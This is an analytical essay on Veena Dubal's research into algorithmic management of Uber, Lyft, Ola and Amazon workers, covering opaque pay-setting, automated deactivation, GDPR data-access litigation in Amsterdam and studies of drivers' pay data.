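# Veena Dubal on algorithmic management and the surveillance of gig workers

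## Who Veena Dubal is and how platforms manage workers through data

Veena Dubal is a professor of law at the University of California, Irvine, who studies how companies such as Uber, Lyft and Amazon manage large workforces with software. In this practice, called algorithmic management, software does a manager's work, such as assigning tasks, setting pay, judging performance and dismissing people. Dubal has a law degree and a doctorate from Berkeley and a courtesy post in anthropology at Irvine. Much like an anthropologist, she spends years among the people she studies. *On Algorithmic Wage Discrimination* (2023) describes how algorithmic management affects drivers' pay. *Data Laws at Work* (2025) examines the European laws that let workers see their data and argues that these laws do too little.

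Dubal's fieldwork began in 2014, after the first drivers' protest outside Uber's headquarters, and ran for more than eight years. Dubal followed Uber and Lyft drivers who were organising, most of them in the San Francisco Bay Area, through thousands of hours of meetings, protests, government hearings, group calls and text threads. Dubal also talked with many of them one to one. At the drivers' request, Dubal also spoke at town halls and legislative hearings and briefed journalists, unions and regulators.

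Fieldwork of this sort can show how drivers reason about an offer, what they suspect, and how both change over the years. It can't measure how common a grievance is among all drivers, since people who join a protest group probably have more grievances than other drivers. It also can't show how the software works. For instance, the suspicion that Uber sends fewer rides to drivers who are close to a bonus came up twenty-eight times in Dubal's interviews and notes between 2020 and 2022. This is good evidence that experienced drivers in these groups believe it, but weak evidence that it's true. Uber told researchers in 2021 that claims of variable pricing based on profiles of its users were "completely unfounded", and Dubal concedes having no way to check the denial.

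### Directing people without giving orders

Uber and Lyft classify their drivers as independent contractors, which in the United States excludes them from the minimum wage, overtime pay and most other protections of employment law. Whether that classification holds up in court depends mainly on how much the company controls the way drivers work. Ordering a driver to be at the airport at six on Friday would be evidence that the driver is an employee, but the company still needs enough drivers there to meet passenger demand.

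According to Dubal, platforms use pay offers instead of orders to direct drivers. A company raises fares around the airport, or promises a bonus to drivers who finish enough trips by the end of the week, and the drivers decide for themselves. Sometimes a company intervenes more directly. In *The Fissured Workplace in Tech*, Dubal describes Esther, a Los Angeles driver who phoned passengers to ask where they were going and cancelled trips that would have left her in areas with few passengers. She considered this a business decision she could make as an independent contractor. In September 2015 Uber deactivated her and about 1,000 others who picked their rides. "Deactivation" is the platforms' term for closing a worker's account, which ends the work.

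Contractor status also let the platforms experiment, because few employment rules restricted them. *Data Laws at Work* lists warehousing, hospitality, cleaning, healthcare and education among the sectors that have since adopted methods first tried on platform workers. One company that markets itself as "Uber for Hospitals" sells software that assigns tasks to porters and nurses by location and rates their performance. In *Life Under the Algorithm*, Dubal and Wells (2026) imagine where this could lead through Elena, a fictional composite. Before dawn, she sees on her phone that her base rate is $31.40 an hour, down from $35 two weeks earlier, less $2.10 for "attendance volatility" and other factors. The evidence is stronger for nursing apps that allocate shifts, set pay and monitor performance, which Katie Wells, a geographer, has studied with co-authors.

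### From monitoring to the next offer

Dubal distinguishes automated monitoring systems from automated decision-making systems. Monitoring systems collect data on workers, such as location, speed and how often they refuse jobs. Decision-making systems use such data to make or support decisions about the workers.

Platforms collect data through the driver's phone, which records the driver's location, speed and response to each request. Some employers also install hardware, as Amazon did when it put cameras with image-recognition software in its contractors' delivery vans. The system marked drivers down when other cars cut them off, which cost them bonuses. *Data Laws at Work* raises the possibility that employers also buy data about workers' lives outside the job, including where they live and what they used to earn.

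The next step is deciding who gets which job. The most concrete description comes from Ola, a ride-hailing company that drivers took to court for their data. Ola stated that it matches cars to customers, and sets the route and price, with a combination of customer and driver data "such as":

- booking cancellation history and booking acceptance history
- distance from the user and proximity to the customer
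- home location preference and payment method preference
- the car's fuel type, lease details and maintenance history
- a fraud probability score
- the history of contacts with customer care

Distance is an expected factor in assigning jobs, but the use of lease information is harder to explain. A driver with a lease payment due might accept worse jobs, or the lease could simply identify cars that belong to a fleet. Ola didn't say how much weight each factor carries, so either explanation is possible. The fraud score is itself produced by software, so an automated estimate of a driver's honesty can cause the allocation system to send jobs to other drivers.

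Until 2022, Uber drivers in California could work out their base fare, which depended on time and mileage. Uber then switched to "upfront" fares, a single amount per trip set by a formula that drivers don't know. It adds a surge to the base fare in areas where it reports high demand, and the surge can differ between two drivers in the same place. Uber also offers some drivers "quests", which are bonuses for finishing a set number of trips. A typical quest pays $50 to $200 for a hundred rides in a week, but the amount can vary between drivers. Dubal sees each kind of pay as a substitute for an instruction: the upfront fare influences whether a driver accepts a ride, the surge where the driver goes, and the quest when and how long the driver works.

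The time between rides matters as much as any of these, because the platforms generally don't pay for it. Dubal puts it at roughly 40 percent of time on the job, citing a 2019 consultants' memo addressed to Uber and Lyft, while *Massachusetts Uber/Lyft Ballot Proposition Would Create Subminimum Wage* gives about 33 percent, based on Uber's own data. A surplus of waiting drivers costs the company almost nothing and gets passengers a car sooner. Dubal infers that Uber has a motive to keep each driver waiting until just before the driver would go home. The motive is clear, but the idea that the software calculates that point for each driver is a guess, and Dubal presents it as one.

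Whatever the driver does next becomes new data. If a driver turns down three short trips in a row, the monitoring system logs the refusals, and the decision-making system may group this driver with others who behave alike and change what it offers the whole group. Drivers adapt too. One driver, Derrick, learned to ignore surges at San Francisco airport after several vanished once the waiting lot had filled up, and others warned each other of "fake" surges by group text. In 2019, two management scientists, Harish Guda and Upender Subramanian, proposed that platforms could misreport demand to move drivers around. Their result is theoretical and isn't evidence that any company does this, but it makes the drivers' suspicion more plausible.

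### Domingo's ninety-sixth ride

Dubal's best-known example opens *The House Always Wins*, an essay on what Dubal calls the "gamblification" of work. Uber had offered a driver named Domingo $100 for completing 96 rides, and he planned to spend it on groceries. At ten o'clock at night he had completed 95 and was in a busy area, but he waited 45 minutes for the last ride.

The bonus averages about $1.04 a ride over the whole quest, but Uber pays all of it on the 96th ride, so a driver who stops at 95 has worked the week for base fares. That alone makes it very hard to go home at ten o'clock, even if the software doesn't manipulate how it assigns rides.

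The example also illustrates algorithmic wage discrimination, Dubal's term for using data to pay workers different and changing amounts for the same work, by rules they cannot see. A friend of Domingo's who drove the same 96 trips without a quest would have earned $100 less. A driver with the same quest who got the last ride immediately would have earned the same amount in 45 fewer minutes. Because the choice of who gets the next ride affects hourly pay, Dubal counts the allocation of work as part of wage-setting.

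Domingo believed that the app was passing him over on purpose. The essay calls the wait "an engineered outcome". Dubal is more careful in the 2023 article, where she quotes Domingo himself: "No way to verify that, but that's what it felt like." The essay sets the night in Los Angeles, while the article's fieldnote is headed San Francisco, May 2020, which may only be where the conversation took place. More importantly, Domingo thinks in the article that Uber hoped he would give up, which would have saved it the bonus, but in the essay he thinks it wanted to keep him on the road. An ordinary lull would have looked the same to him. Only Uber has the records to settle the matter, by comparing waits before a last quest ride with the waits of other drivers nearby at the same hour.

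### The case for these systems, and the replies

Defenders of algorithmic management say that it lets people choose their hours, applies the same rules to everyone, matches supply to demand efficiently and removes the prejudices of human supervisors.

The point about prejudice has some force, since no dispatcher at Uber gives the good jobs to friends. But a study of more than a million Uber drivers, co-written by a company economist, found that women earned about 7 percent less than men. It attributed the gap to experience on the platform, driving speed, and the effects of surge pricing and idle time. Dubal replies that, whatever the drivers' habits, the company chose a pay formula that rewards speed and certain locations, which is compatible with the study's explanation. Whether the system is efficient depends on whose time one counts, since passengers get short waits partly because drivers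 spend a long time idle.

The platforms' serious argument is flexible hours, which drivers do value and which led many to choose the work. According to company figures cited by the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, 96 percent of Lyft drivers have other work or are students, and 90 percent of DoorDash couriers deliver for less than ten hours a week. CommonWealth Beacon's *AG's gig driver settlement is a good start, but only a start* reports that the third or so of drivers who work 20 hours or more a week handle 80 percent of Uber and Lyft trips. Each side describes the drivers who suit its case as typical. The figures don't conflict, because most drivers work casually and a minority who work longer hours do most of the driving.

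People also disagree about whether flexible hours depend on contractor status. OnLabor's *Enough with the Flexibility Trope* points out that the law doesn't require employers to fix people's schedules. OnLabor's *Why Flexibility Is Not Just a Trope* answers that platforms let drivers choose their hours largely to avoid looking like employers, and that once a court has called them employers, they may as well take control of schedules. That seems a fair prediction about incentives, and Uber has suggested that it would concentrate the work among fewer drivers. But the one real test that Dubal cites had a different result. Johnston and colleagues (2022) studied a delivery company, Bring Your Package, that turned its contractors into employees, and found no loss of flexibility for the workers or efficiency for the firm. This is only one company, though, and it is much smaller than Uber.

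Better data would help, but the platforms hold it and rarely share it. Even when they do, estimates of pay can depend heavily on accounting choices. In 2020 a Cornell team funded by Uber and Lyft estimated that a typical Seattle driver earned about $23 an hour, while economists working for the city, using similar data, estimated $9.74. Most of the difference came from whether they subtracted the cost of the car.

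Massachusetts sued Uber and Lyft in 2020 and used the lawsuit to obtain years of internal company evidence. The state's lead expert witness was David Weil, a former head of the US Labor Department's wage and hour division. In *The Dangerous Myth of Flexibility* (2026), Weil draws on the public part of his testimony to argue that flexibility is a myth the companies promote because it benefits them. Cory Doctorow (2026), in *Workplace "flexibility" isn't*, describes this as a transfer of business risk to workers. A restaurant that puts a waiter on a five-hour shift with no customers still owes $36.25 under the federal minimum wage, while a platform with too many drivers on the road owes them nothing for the time they spend waiting.

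Heller School's *Massachusetts Attorney General Announces Lawsuit Against Uber and Lyft* (2020) records that Weil, then the school's dean, joined the press conference that launched the suit, so he is not a neutral witness. The case never produced a ruling on whether the drivers were employees, because the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office settled in 2024 for $175 million and new benefits, including, according to its announcement, paid sick leave and help with health insurance. The argument about risk doesn't depend on Weil's neutrality, though, since nobody disputes that waiting time goes unpaid. Uber's chief legal officer, Tony West, presented the settlement as a way to give drivers benefits "while preserving the flexibility they want", which is hard to reconcile with the companies' claim that drivers must choose between the two.

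### What European law lets workers ask for

Workers in Europe can find out how these systems use their data through the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU law in force since May 2018 that gives people rights over data about them. Article 15 entitles a person to find out whether an organisation is processing their data and to get a copy. Article 20 lets people obtain, in machine-readable form, data they have provided and take it elsewhere, for example to an analyst or a rival platform. Article 22 gives them the right not to be subject to a decision made by software alone if it has legal effects or affects them to a similar degree, as losing a job would. The exceptions include decisions necessary for a contract, but even then the person can demand that a human intervene and can contest the outcome. For decisions of the kind Article 22 covers, Article 15 also entitles people to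 "meaningful information about the logic involved" and the likely consequences.

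## How software compares, suspends and dismisses workers

Article 22 matters most to workers when they face dismissal, since a driver without an account earns nothing. But to keep the job, a worker first needs to know what standard to meet, and Dubal argues that software has changed the kind of standard workers face.

Under the scientific management that the engineer Frederick Taylor promoted in the early twentieth century, employers studied each task, worked out the most efficient way to do it and told workers the resulting rule. Supervisors judged each worker against it. Workers who obeyed kept their jobs, and ideally those who excelled earned more. Taylor thought workers could even use such rules as a "code of law" when they complained to management.

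Dubal calls the newer method relational control. Employers judge and steer workers by comparing them with other workers, under rules that keep changing, instead of by fixed standards. James Farrar, a former Uber driver, founded the non-profit Worker Info Exchange to demand data on drivers' behalf. He told Dubal that when the data arrives, "We understand the logic and then the rule changes."

This can hurt someone who does nothing wrong. In an invented example, eight people pack boxes in a warehouse, and each day's target is the pace that six of the eight reach. On Monday they pack 100, 96, 92, 90, 88, 86, 84 and 80 boxes an hour. The sixth-fastest packs 86, so Ana, at 88, meets the target. On Tuesday Ana packs 88 again, but the two colleagues just behind her speed up to 91 and 89. The sixth-fastest pace is now 89, and Ana misses the target. If she packs 90 on Wednesday and the others keep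 their pace, the target rises to 90 and the colleague at 89 misses it instead. Unless there are ties, two people miss the target every day, however fast all eight work. This is why Dubal fears that explaining such a system to workers could make things worse, by encouraging them to try to work faster than each other.

The example depends on the company recalculating the target every day. If the company kept the same target for three months, all eight could reach it, and it would work much like a quota in an old factory, though factory owners also tended to raise those quotas once workers had sped up.

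### Amazon's productivity targets

Dubal's main evidence for relational dismissal comes from Amazon. According to *Data Laws at Work*, leaked documents show that Amazon dismisses warehouse workers when their productivity falls to the bottom 25 percent. The footnote cites Lecher's 2019 article *How Amazon automatically tracks and fires warehouse workers for 'productivity'*, which reports on a letter from an Amazon lawyer to the National Labor Relations Board, a federal agency that had received a complaint from a dismissed worker.

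The letter described dismissals at a warehouse in Baltimore between August 2017 and September 2018. CBS News' *Amazon under fire for software that recommends firing workers* reports that about 300 full-time workers, roughly 10 percent of the workforce, were dismissed, and quotes the lawyer as saying that the system generated warnings and terminations "without input from supervisors". Ten percent in about a year is a lot, but a rule that dismissed everyone in the slowest quarter would have removed more workers.

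A different leak, from Amazon's Canadian warehouses, suggests a milder rule with the same number. PressProgress' *Leaked Documents Show How Amazon's Automated Systems Force Canadian Workers to Scan* quotes internal guidance that sets expectations at the level 75 percent of workers meet or beat, so the slowest quarter miss the target when Amazon sets it. But the guidance reserves "quality corrective action" for the bottom 5 percent. This starts with written warnings, and a third may lead to dismissal. If the American warehouses used a similar scheme, Dubal's sentence probably conflates missing the target with losing the job.

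Amazon itself says that it judges warehouse workers against the results of everyone at their site, as *Data Laws at Work* notes, so the comparison is well supported. In Canada it announces new rates periodically, so workers could, at least in principle, learn the target that applies between announcements. But a worker called Alex told PressProgress that his trainer said the rate was 400 items an hour and that he later heard it was 450.

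Amazon also uses fixed rules that Taylor would have recognised. Guidance from Amazon (2023) on "time off task", meaning unexplained gaps in a worker's activity, prescribes a first written warning for 30 to 59 minutes and dismissal for two hours in a single day. Reuters' *Behind Amazon's 13,000 Disciplinary Notices at New York Warehouse* (2022) describes a New Jersey worker who had beaten his target for weeks. When he fell to 164 items an hour, below the target of about 175, managers warned him that he could lose his job. Both rules are harsh. Constant measurement lets the company punish small lapses, whether or not it compares workers with each other.

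Software that compares workers can also miss good work. An advocate told Dubal about a poultry plant in Los Angeles County that gave its workers wearable devices to measure how fast and how well they plucked chickens. The workers had developed their own techniques, which the devices couldn't capture.

Amazon denied that software fires anyone and said that its own lawyer's letter was wrong. KUOW's *Amazon denies report that it fires workers by robot* reports that, even in the process the letter described, managers asked workers about gaps in their activity and could stop a warning if the answer satisfied them. If the managers did nothing, that process continued towards dismissal.

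### How a driver loses an account

Uber and Lyft drivers have no on-site manager who might stop a warning. Deactivation starts with a signal such as a passenger's complaint, a falling average rating, a problem in a background check or a pattern of trips that looks suspicious. Uber says on its website that background checks are the most common reason drivers lose access, Bienasz reports in *Entrepreneur*.

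Software then compares the signal with a threshold. The organising group Rideshare Drivers United says from experience that an average rating of 4.6 out of 5 typically puts a driver at risk. The software may calculate a score for suspicious behaviour, like the "fraud probability score" that Ola's drivers went to court over.

The company can block the account at this point, before hearing from the driver. Many drivers find out when they open the app to start work. A message may give a general reason or none, and a link may let the driver send evidence. Staff may then restore the account, leave it blocked or close it for good.

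James Jordan, who had driven for Uber in Los Angeles County since 2016, lost his account in 2022 after he refused rides that would have taken him out of his way at the end of a ten-hour shift. He appealed and offered footage from his dashboard camera, but nobody accepted the offer. He learned only when he went to small claims court that the stated reason was a set of old passenger complaints.

It is sometimes right to suspend a driver before investigating. If a passenger reports that a driver is drunk, Uber can't responsibly let that driver keep working during an appeal. One driver lost access for 36 hours after such a report, which he says was false. That was unfair to him, but a short suspension may still be a sensible policy. Permanently closing an account without looking at the driver's evidence is much harder to defend.

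### Fraud flags and face checks

In law, fraud generally means deliberate deception for gain, and the accuser has to prove it. A fraud score only estimates how closely a driver's behaviour resembles patterns that the company wants to stop. Dubal points out that each company defines "fraud" for itself and may use the word for what is really a judgement about performance. The software could, for example, fail to distinguish a driver who cancels many trips for good reasons from one who cancels to exploit the app.

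EU countries generally require a fair reason for dismissing an employee, and an accusation of fraud sounds like one. A driver who doesn't know which trips led to the accusation can hardly show that it is a pretext.

Face checks can lock out honest drivers too. The driver takes a selfie, and software compares it with a stored photo to check that nobody else is using the account. If the two look too different, the software rejects the driver. A stricter threshold keeps out more impostors but also more genuine drivers. The EU's 2024 Platform Work Directive, which regulates automated management of platform workers, restricts the use of biometric data but still allows these checks.

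Dubal warns that photo identity checks make more mistakes with people of colour, and cites *Gender Shades*, a 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru. *Gender Shades* tested software that classifies people's gender from photos, not software that checks whether two photos show the same person. Dubal also calls the errors false positives, but a false positive in an identity check lets an impostor in. Drivers lose work when the check wrongly rejects them, an error *Gender Shades* didn't measure.

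### What 810 drivers reported

The most detailed figures on deactivation come from Rideshare Drivers United's *Fired by An App* (2023), a survey the group ran with Asian Americans Advancing Justice – Asian Law Caucus, a civil rights organisation. Between April and July 2022, 810 current and former Uber and Lyft drivers in California filled in an online questionnaire in English, Spanish, Chinese or Arabic. Fifteen later gave interviews.

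- 66 percent had lost access to an account at least once, temporarily or permanently.
- 30 percent of deactivated drivers said that the company gave them no reason.
- Among those who could name a reason, 42 percent cited a customer complaint and 10 percent a low rating.
- 40 percent of deactivated Uber drivers, and 16 percent at Lyft, said they got too little information about how to appeal.
- 10 percent at each company appealed successfully.
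- 18 percent of deactivated drivers lost their car afterwards, and 12 percent lost their home.

The two-thirds figure counts all deactivations, not only permanent ones. Among drivers who had been deactivated, 40 percent at Uber and 24 percent at Lyft reported a permanent deactivation. The figure also can't be generalised to all of California's drivers, because the organisers recruited through their own members, Facebook advertisements and community groups, and they acknowledge that drivers who had been deactivated may have been keener to answer. Driving was the main source of income for 81 percent of respondents, whereas the companies' figures suggest that most drivers work casually. The survey is better evidence of what happens to committed drivers after a deactivation than of how many drivers experience one.

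Drivers of colour were more likely than white drivers to report being deactivated (69 percent compared with 57 percent). Mission Local (2023) puts the figure for East Asian drivers at 80 percent. Prejudiced complaints could explain part of the gap, as half of the drivers who reported racial discrimination by customers said the customer had filed a complaint against them. Differences in working hours or in how drivers were recruited for the survey could also explain part of it. The Chinese Progressive Association and the Yemeni American Association helped distribute the survey, and drivers who already needed help may have been more likely to hear about it from them.

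Uber describes its review process as "human-led" and says specially trained staff look for behaviour that could endanger passengers. Both this and the drivers' complaints could be true, because someone can review a file without contacting the driver. Drivers also can't tell from a standard message whether anyone read their evidence. Warnings seem to be inadequate elsewhere too. In a New York survey covered by Work-Bites' *NYC App-Based Drivers*, 67 percent of Uber drivers deactivated for "multiple complaints" said they hadn't heard about the earlier complaints.

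Most private employers in the United States can dismiss workers for any reason that isn't illegal. A few local laws give app workers more protection. Seattle's ordinance, in force since January 2025, generally requires app companies to give workers 14 days' notice of a deactivation and a way to challenge it.

### The Amsterdam ruling and the €825 million fine

Drivers in Europe could invoke Article 22. In April 2021 an Amsterdam court ordered Uber to reinstate a group of drivers within a week. UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021) describes the short decision. In a separate case, decided on 4 April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal examined Uber's human review more closely.

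Uber had accused the drivers in that case of fraud without speaking to them first and, as BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* recounts, told them that its decision was final. Uber argued that people, not software, had made the decisions. It had told the lower court about an "Operational Risk team", according to EU Law Analysis (2021), and on appeal it described staff in Kraków who investigated each fraud signal by hand.

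The appeal court wanted evidence that Uber's reviewers did more than approve what the software had flagged. European guidelines require a reviewer with the authority and competence to change the decision. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, the court reasoned that Uber hadn't shown that its review was much more than symbolic, and that there were no examples of the team talking to a suspended driver before deciding whether to close the account. Eurofound, an EU agency that studies working conditions, also reports that the court rejected Uber's "human in the loop" defence.

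The drivers won an explanation. Metikoš (2023) notes in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a Dutch legal commentary, that the court required information on the factors behind a decision and their approximate weights, although it refused one driver's request. In October 2023 a lower court found that Uber still hadn't complied in two drivers' cases. The drivers' union ADCU puts the resulting penalty at €584,000.

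Public enforcement took longer. In 2020 the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights association, complained to France's data protection authority, the CNIL, on behalf of more than 170 Uber drivers. The Dutch data protection authority led the case because Uber's main European establishment is in the Netherlands. On 21 August 2026 the Dutch authority announced that it had fined Uber €824,990,000 for conduct between 2018 and 2022.

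According to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), the Dutch authority found that Uber had temporarily suspended drivers on suspicion of fraud and had deactivated others, temporarily or permanently, because of low customer ratings. The authority classed these as automated decisions because of "the complete absence of human intervention in the decision-making process". IO+'s *Uber fined €825M* (2026) reports that the authority also found Uber had not properly told drivers that software was making the decisions.

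Uber called the fine disproportionate and said it would appeal. It said that most suspensions were brief, that a human was always involved in permanent deactivations, and that it had ended the practices in question years ago. It added that it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe over low ratings in 2021. That number covers one year and leaves out suspensions for suspected fraud, so it is of little use for estimating how many drivers lost income. Uber's claim that a human was always involved in permanent deactivations contradicts the authority's finding on low ratings.

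The finding on fraud covers only temporary suspensions. The drivers in the 2023 case had lost their accounts permanently, after an at least nominal review. The fine therefore adds little to the court's answer on how thorough a human review must be.

In January 2025 Dubal judged that access to data had done little to stop what workers saw as "arbitrary and abusive terminations and suspensions". The fine is strong evidence against a broader claim that the GDPR does little about automated dismissal. If Uber did end the practices years ago, GDPR complaints and lawsuits may have changed its behaviour even before Dubal wrote, though Uber could have had other reasons.

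Dubal's judgement about access to data still largely holds. The fine rests mainly on Article 22, which restricts what a company may do, so it is closer to the bans Dubal favours than to a right to information. It also came six years after the complaint and doesn't restore anyone's account or lost earnings.

Article 22 also does little for a driver who gets a real human review under unfair criteria. Suppose passengers mark a driver down for his accent until his average falls below the cut-off. A trained employee with the power to overrule the software checks the average, finds it correct and closes the account. Discrimination law might help the driver, but Article 22 would not, because the decision was not fully automated. On the Amsterdam court's reading, the right to an explanation of the software's logic also covers only fully automated decisions, so he would lose that too.

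Metikoš objects that software often plays a crucial part in decisions made by a human, and prefers the approach of Austria's data protection authority, which granted a request for an explanation in such a case in 2020. Under the Dutch reading, a company that adds a genuine reviewer avoids both the restriction and the duty to explain, even if software still determines which drivers are reviewed.

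## What drivers won and received when they demanded their data

James Farrar began demanding drivers' data after Uber used his own data against him. In 2016 he and another driver, Yaseen Aslam, told a British employment tribunal that Uber had wrongly classed them as self-employed. Uber replied that Farrar was free to act like a small businessman, since it hadn't disciplined him for turning down a large share of its rides. It gave the tribunal his data for one week, in which he worked 91 hours and refused 60 percent of the rides Uber sent him.

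This puzzled Farrar, who remembered working hard. He found a document Uber had given him when he joined, which said a productive driver was expected to complete 1.4 to 1.5 trips an hour. According to *Data Laws at Work*, he had completed far more. The same records could support either side, but only Uber had them. The drivers still won in 2021, when the UK Supreme Court agreed that they were "workers", a status that entitles them to the minimum wage and holiday pay under British law. By then Farrar had founded Worker Info Exchange, which uses the GDPR to get such records for other drivers.

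### How a request works and where it breaks down

A driver can ask a company directly for a copy of their data, or sign an affidavit that lets Worker Info Exchange send the request and receive the answer. Uber typically sends back 40 to 45 files, most of them spreadsheets, from different parts of its internal systems, according to *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025). The researchers, computer scientists at the University of Oxford, had to build a tool to turn the files into something Worker Info Exchange's staff could use.

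Many drivers don't get the data they request. Fortune (2020) quotes a complaint from the drivers' side that Uber "always blocks the process" and won't deal with drivers collectively. An Uber spokesperson replied that the company's privacy staff try to give people all the data they have a right to. In Swissinfo's *I’ll be AI’s worst nightmare*, Brahim Ben Ali, who drove for Uber in France until 2019, says the company refused his requests or met them only in part.

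When the files do arrive, whole categories of data may be missing. Uber included telematics, a kind of safety data about driving, in its 2019 responses but not in those from 2020 and 2021. Drivers could notice the gap only by comparison with the earlier responses, and they couldn't tell whether Uber had stopped collecting the data or stopped sharing it. Some companies have sent data in formats that a computer can't process, which makes it nearly useless to someone with thousands of trips to check.

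Courts also expect a request to be fairly specific, but Farrar told Dubal that this is hard when drivers don't know what data a company holds. Worker Info Exchange has found that companies tend to deny practices they would rather not disclose, so asking an open question first doesn't help much. Companies are more reluctant to explain how their software uses the data than to hand over the data itself, often arguing that an explanation would reveal trade secrets.

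### The two access rulings of April 2023

Worker Info Exchange and the drivers' union ADCU challenged these refusals in court. On 4 April 2023, the same day it ruled on Uber's deactivations, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal decided two cases about access to data, one against Ola and one against Uber.

Three drivers whom Ola had dismissed requested their data in June 2020. They worked out what to ask for from Ola's privacy policy, which mentioned a "fraud probability score" and an "earning profile". They asked for both, for an explanation of how Ola allocates rides, and for trip and payment records so that they could check their pay.

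Ola argued that the score fell under the GDPR's rules on automated decisions only if software then made a decision based on it. The court instead asked whether software alone had produced the score, because the score itself significantly affected the driver. The court treated the earning profile and the allocation of rides the same way.

The difference matters when a human makes the final decision. Suppose software gives a driver a high fraud score, and an employee looks at it and closes the account. Under the court's reasoning, the score can still be an automated decision that the company has to explain, whereas Ola's argument could exempt the whole process from the rules because an employee was involved.

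Ola also said that the information contained trade secrets and details of its security measures, but the court found that Ola hadn't substantiated this. The court ordered Ola to give the drivers "the most important assessment criteria and their role in the automated decisions". Ola didn't have to explain its algorithms in technical detail, but it had to tell the drivers enough to understand the reasons for a decision and check whether it was correct.

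The case against Uber concerned pay and the allocation of work. Dubal counts eight drivers, while the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre counts six. The drivers asked about "batched matching", which pairs groups of drivers and passengers, and about upfront pricing. According to WageIndicator, they also asked how Uber calculates average ratings.

Dubal reports that Uber argued an explanation would reveal trade secrets to competitors and help drivers get around its systems. The court replied that the systems affected the drivers "to a considerable extent" and that this outweighed Uber's interest in secrecy. It ordered Uber to explain how it uses drivers' data and profiles to set pay and prices. Both companies had two months to comply or face daily penalties.

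Eurofound summarises the outcome as a rule that trade secrets can't justify withholding information needed to explain an algorithmic decision, but Dubal's account suggests a narrower rule. Ola lost on this point because it hadn't backed up its claim, and Uber lost because the drivers' interest outweighed its own. A company that documents a real secret might still be able to withhold some details.

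### What the drivers received

Dubal takes a bleak view of the aftermath. One advocate described the data that Ola handed over as "horse shit". Ola's only explanation of how it allocates work was its list of unweighted factors. Dubal writes that Uber paid the drivers a high penalty instead of giving them adequate information. The rules on pay and dismissal had both changed in the three years since the drivers filed their claims.

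The footnote for Ola's list of factors cites a public policy page dated July 2018, almost two years before the drivers made their request. The list shows how little Ola told drivers before the lawsuit, but it can't show how Ola answered the court's order unless Ola sent the same list again.

The €584,000 penalty, which ADCU says grew by €4,000 with each further day of non-compliance, came from the deactivation case. Dubal's source for the payments is Farrar, who may have been talking about that case. Dubal's footnote for the pay ruling also gives the case number that WageIndicator lists for the deactivation ruling, so Dubal may have mixed up the two rulings. If the quotations also come from the deactivation ruling, Uber's warning that drivers would get around its systems was probably about fraud checks, where secrecy is easier to defend than in setting pay.

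Dubal reports that Uber still hadn't provided adequate information about its pay system when she wrote, more than a year after the deadline. Farrar and other advocates were in a good position to know whether it had.

Dubal grants that data requests have helped. Some drivers got their jobs back after Worker Info Exchange requested their data, though the work was "extremely time consuming". Drivers can use what they learn to organise, and evidence that software controls their work can support a claim to employment rights. Eurofound reports that in 2021 an Amsterdam court cited algorithmic management and the disciplining effect of ratings among its reasons for calling Uber drivers employees. But according to Eurofound (2026), the Amsterdam Court of Appeal rejected employee status for Uber's drivers as a whole in January 2026.

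### Did transparency fail, or did it never arrive?

Dubal calls the litigation a "natural experiment" and writes that its success "proves the insufficiency of current regulation". In a natural experiment, an outside event changes conditions for some people and not for others, and researchers compare the two groups. Here the change would be that some drivers learned how the software treats them. But the two cases involved eleven drivers at most, Dubal doesn't compare them with any other group, and by her own account they never got a full explanation. The litigation therefore provides little evidence about the effects of giving drivers that information.

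A driver who has just lost an account can't wait three years for an appeal court to order an explanation, and can't pay for the lawyers. If even a union and a specialist non-profit struggle to get an answer, the right of access currently gives individuals little protection. I think Dubal's evidence supports this conclusion well.

Dubal's larger claim is that drivers would gain little even from full disclosure, because the software compares them with each other and its rules keep changing. The cases can't test that claim. A proper test would need a company that explained its system fully, and enough drivers to see whether they earned more or kept their accounts longer. Farrar's remark that drivers understand the logic just before it changes is also in some tension with the complaint that companies never disclosed their rules, though perhaps drivers work out part of the logic from their own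 data.

### What 258 drivers' data revealed about pay

Drivers' requests produced a large body of data, though not the formulas behind it. Binns and colleagues analysed the records of 258 British drivers who had requested their data through Worker Info Exchange. The records covered more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024. Drivers and organisers helped the researchers choose what to measure, partly in a workshop with 15 drivers.

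The study centres on "dynamic pricing", which Uber introduced in London in February 2023 and across the UK by that summer. Uber had previously kept a fixed share of each fare, most recently 25 percent, so a driver earned £15 from a £20 trip. Under dynamic pricing, the passenger's fare and the driver's pay vary independently. Uber also removed the fare from drivers' weekly reports and banned them from asking passengers what they had paid.

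The data drivers received still included the fare. Uber's files had no trip number linking fares to payments, so the researchers matched them by time. They couldn't do this for the year before dynamic pricing, because Uber had changed the meaning of the fare field in February 2022.

| | Before dynamic pricing | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average hourly pay, counting waiting time | £22.20 | £19.06 |
| Average hourly pay, not counting waiting time | £37.01 | £35.91 |
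| Uber's median share of the fare | 25% | 29% |
| What Uber kept per driver for each hour on a trip | £8.47 | £11.70 |

The pay figures compare the year before the change with the year after. They are adjusted for inflation but don't subtract costs such as fuel and insurance. Of the 114 drivers with records for both years, 93 earned less per hour afterwards and 21 earned more. In the last row, the earlier period is longer, from January 2020 to February 2022, and includes the pandemic, so part of that increase may have other causes.

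Uber has said its share remained stable, and the simple average across trips did stay at 25 percent. But Uber tends to take a larger share of expensive trips. If Uber kept 10 percent of a £10 fare and 40 percent of a £40 fare, its average share would be 25 percent, but it would keep £17 of the £50 that passengers paid, or 34 percent. A driver who sees only an average can't detect this. Around the start of 2025, Uber began showing drivers a weekly average, but still no figures for single trips.

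The researchers also tested how well past trips predict pay. A model trained on trips from 2021 accounted for about 84 percent of the variation in pay in 2022. A model trained on 2022 did worse on 2023 than guessing the same average for every trip. But a model trained on 2023 accounted for about 89 percent of the variation in 2024. Uber changed its pay rules drastically once, and the new pattern then held well enough to predict the following year's pay, which counts against the idea that the rules change too fast for anyone to learn them. Still, a single driver would find that pattern much harder to see than researchers with pooled data and more than 60 variables per trip.

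The sample is small compared with the roughly 100,000 Uber drivers in the UK, and drivers with grievances may have been more likely to join. The study also can't show that dynamic pricing caused the fall in hourly pay. Drivers in the workshop blamed longer waits partly on an influx of new drivers, and that influx could have lowered pay under the old system too. The findings on how Uber divides each fare are firmer, because the new pricing directly determines that split.

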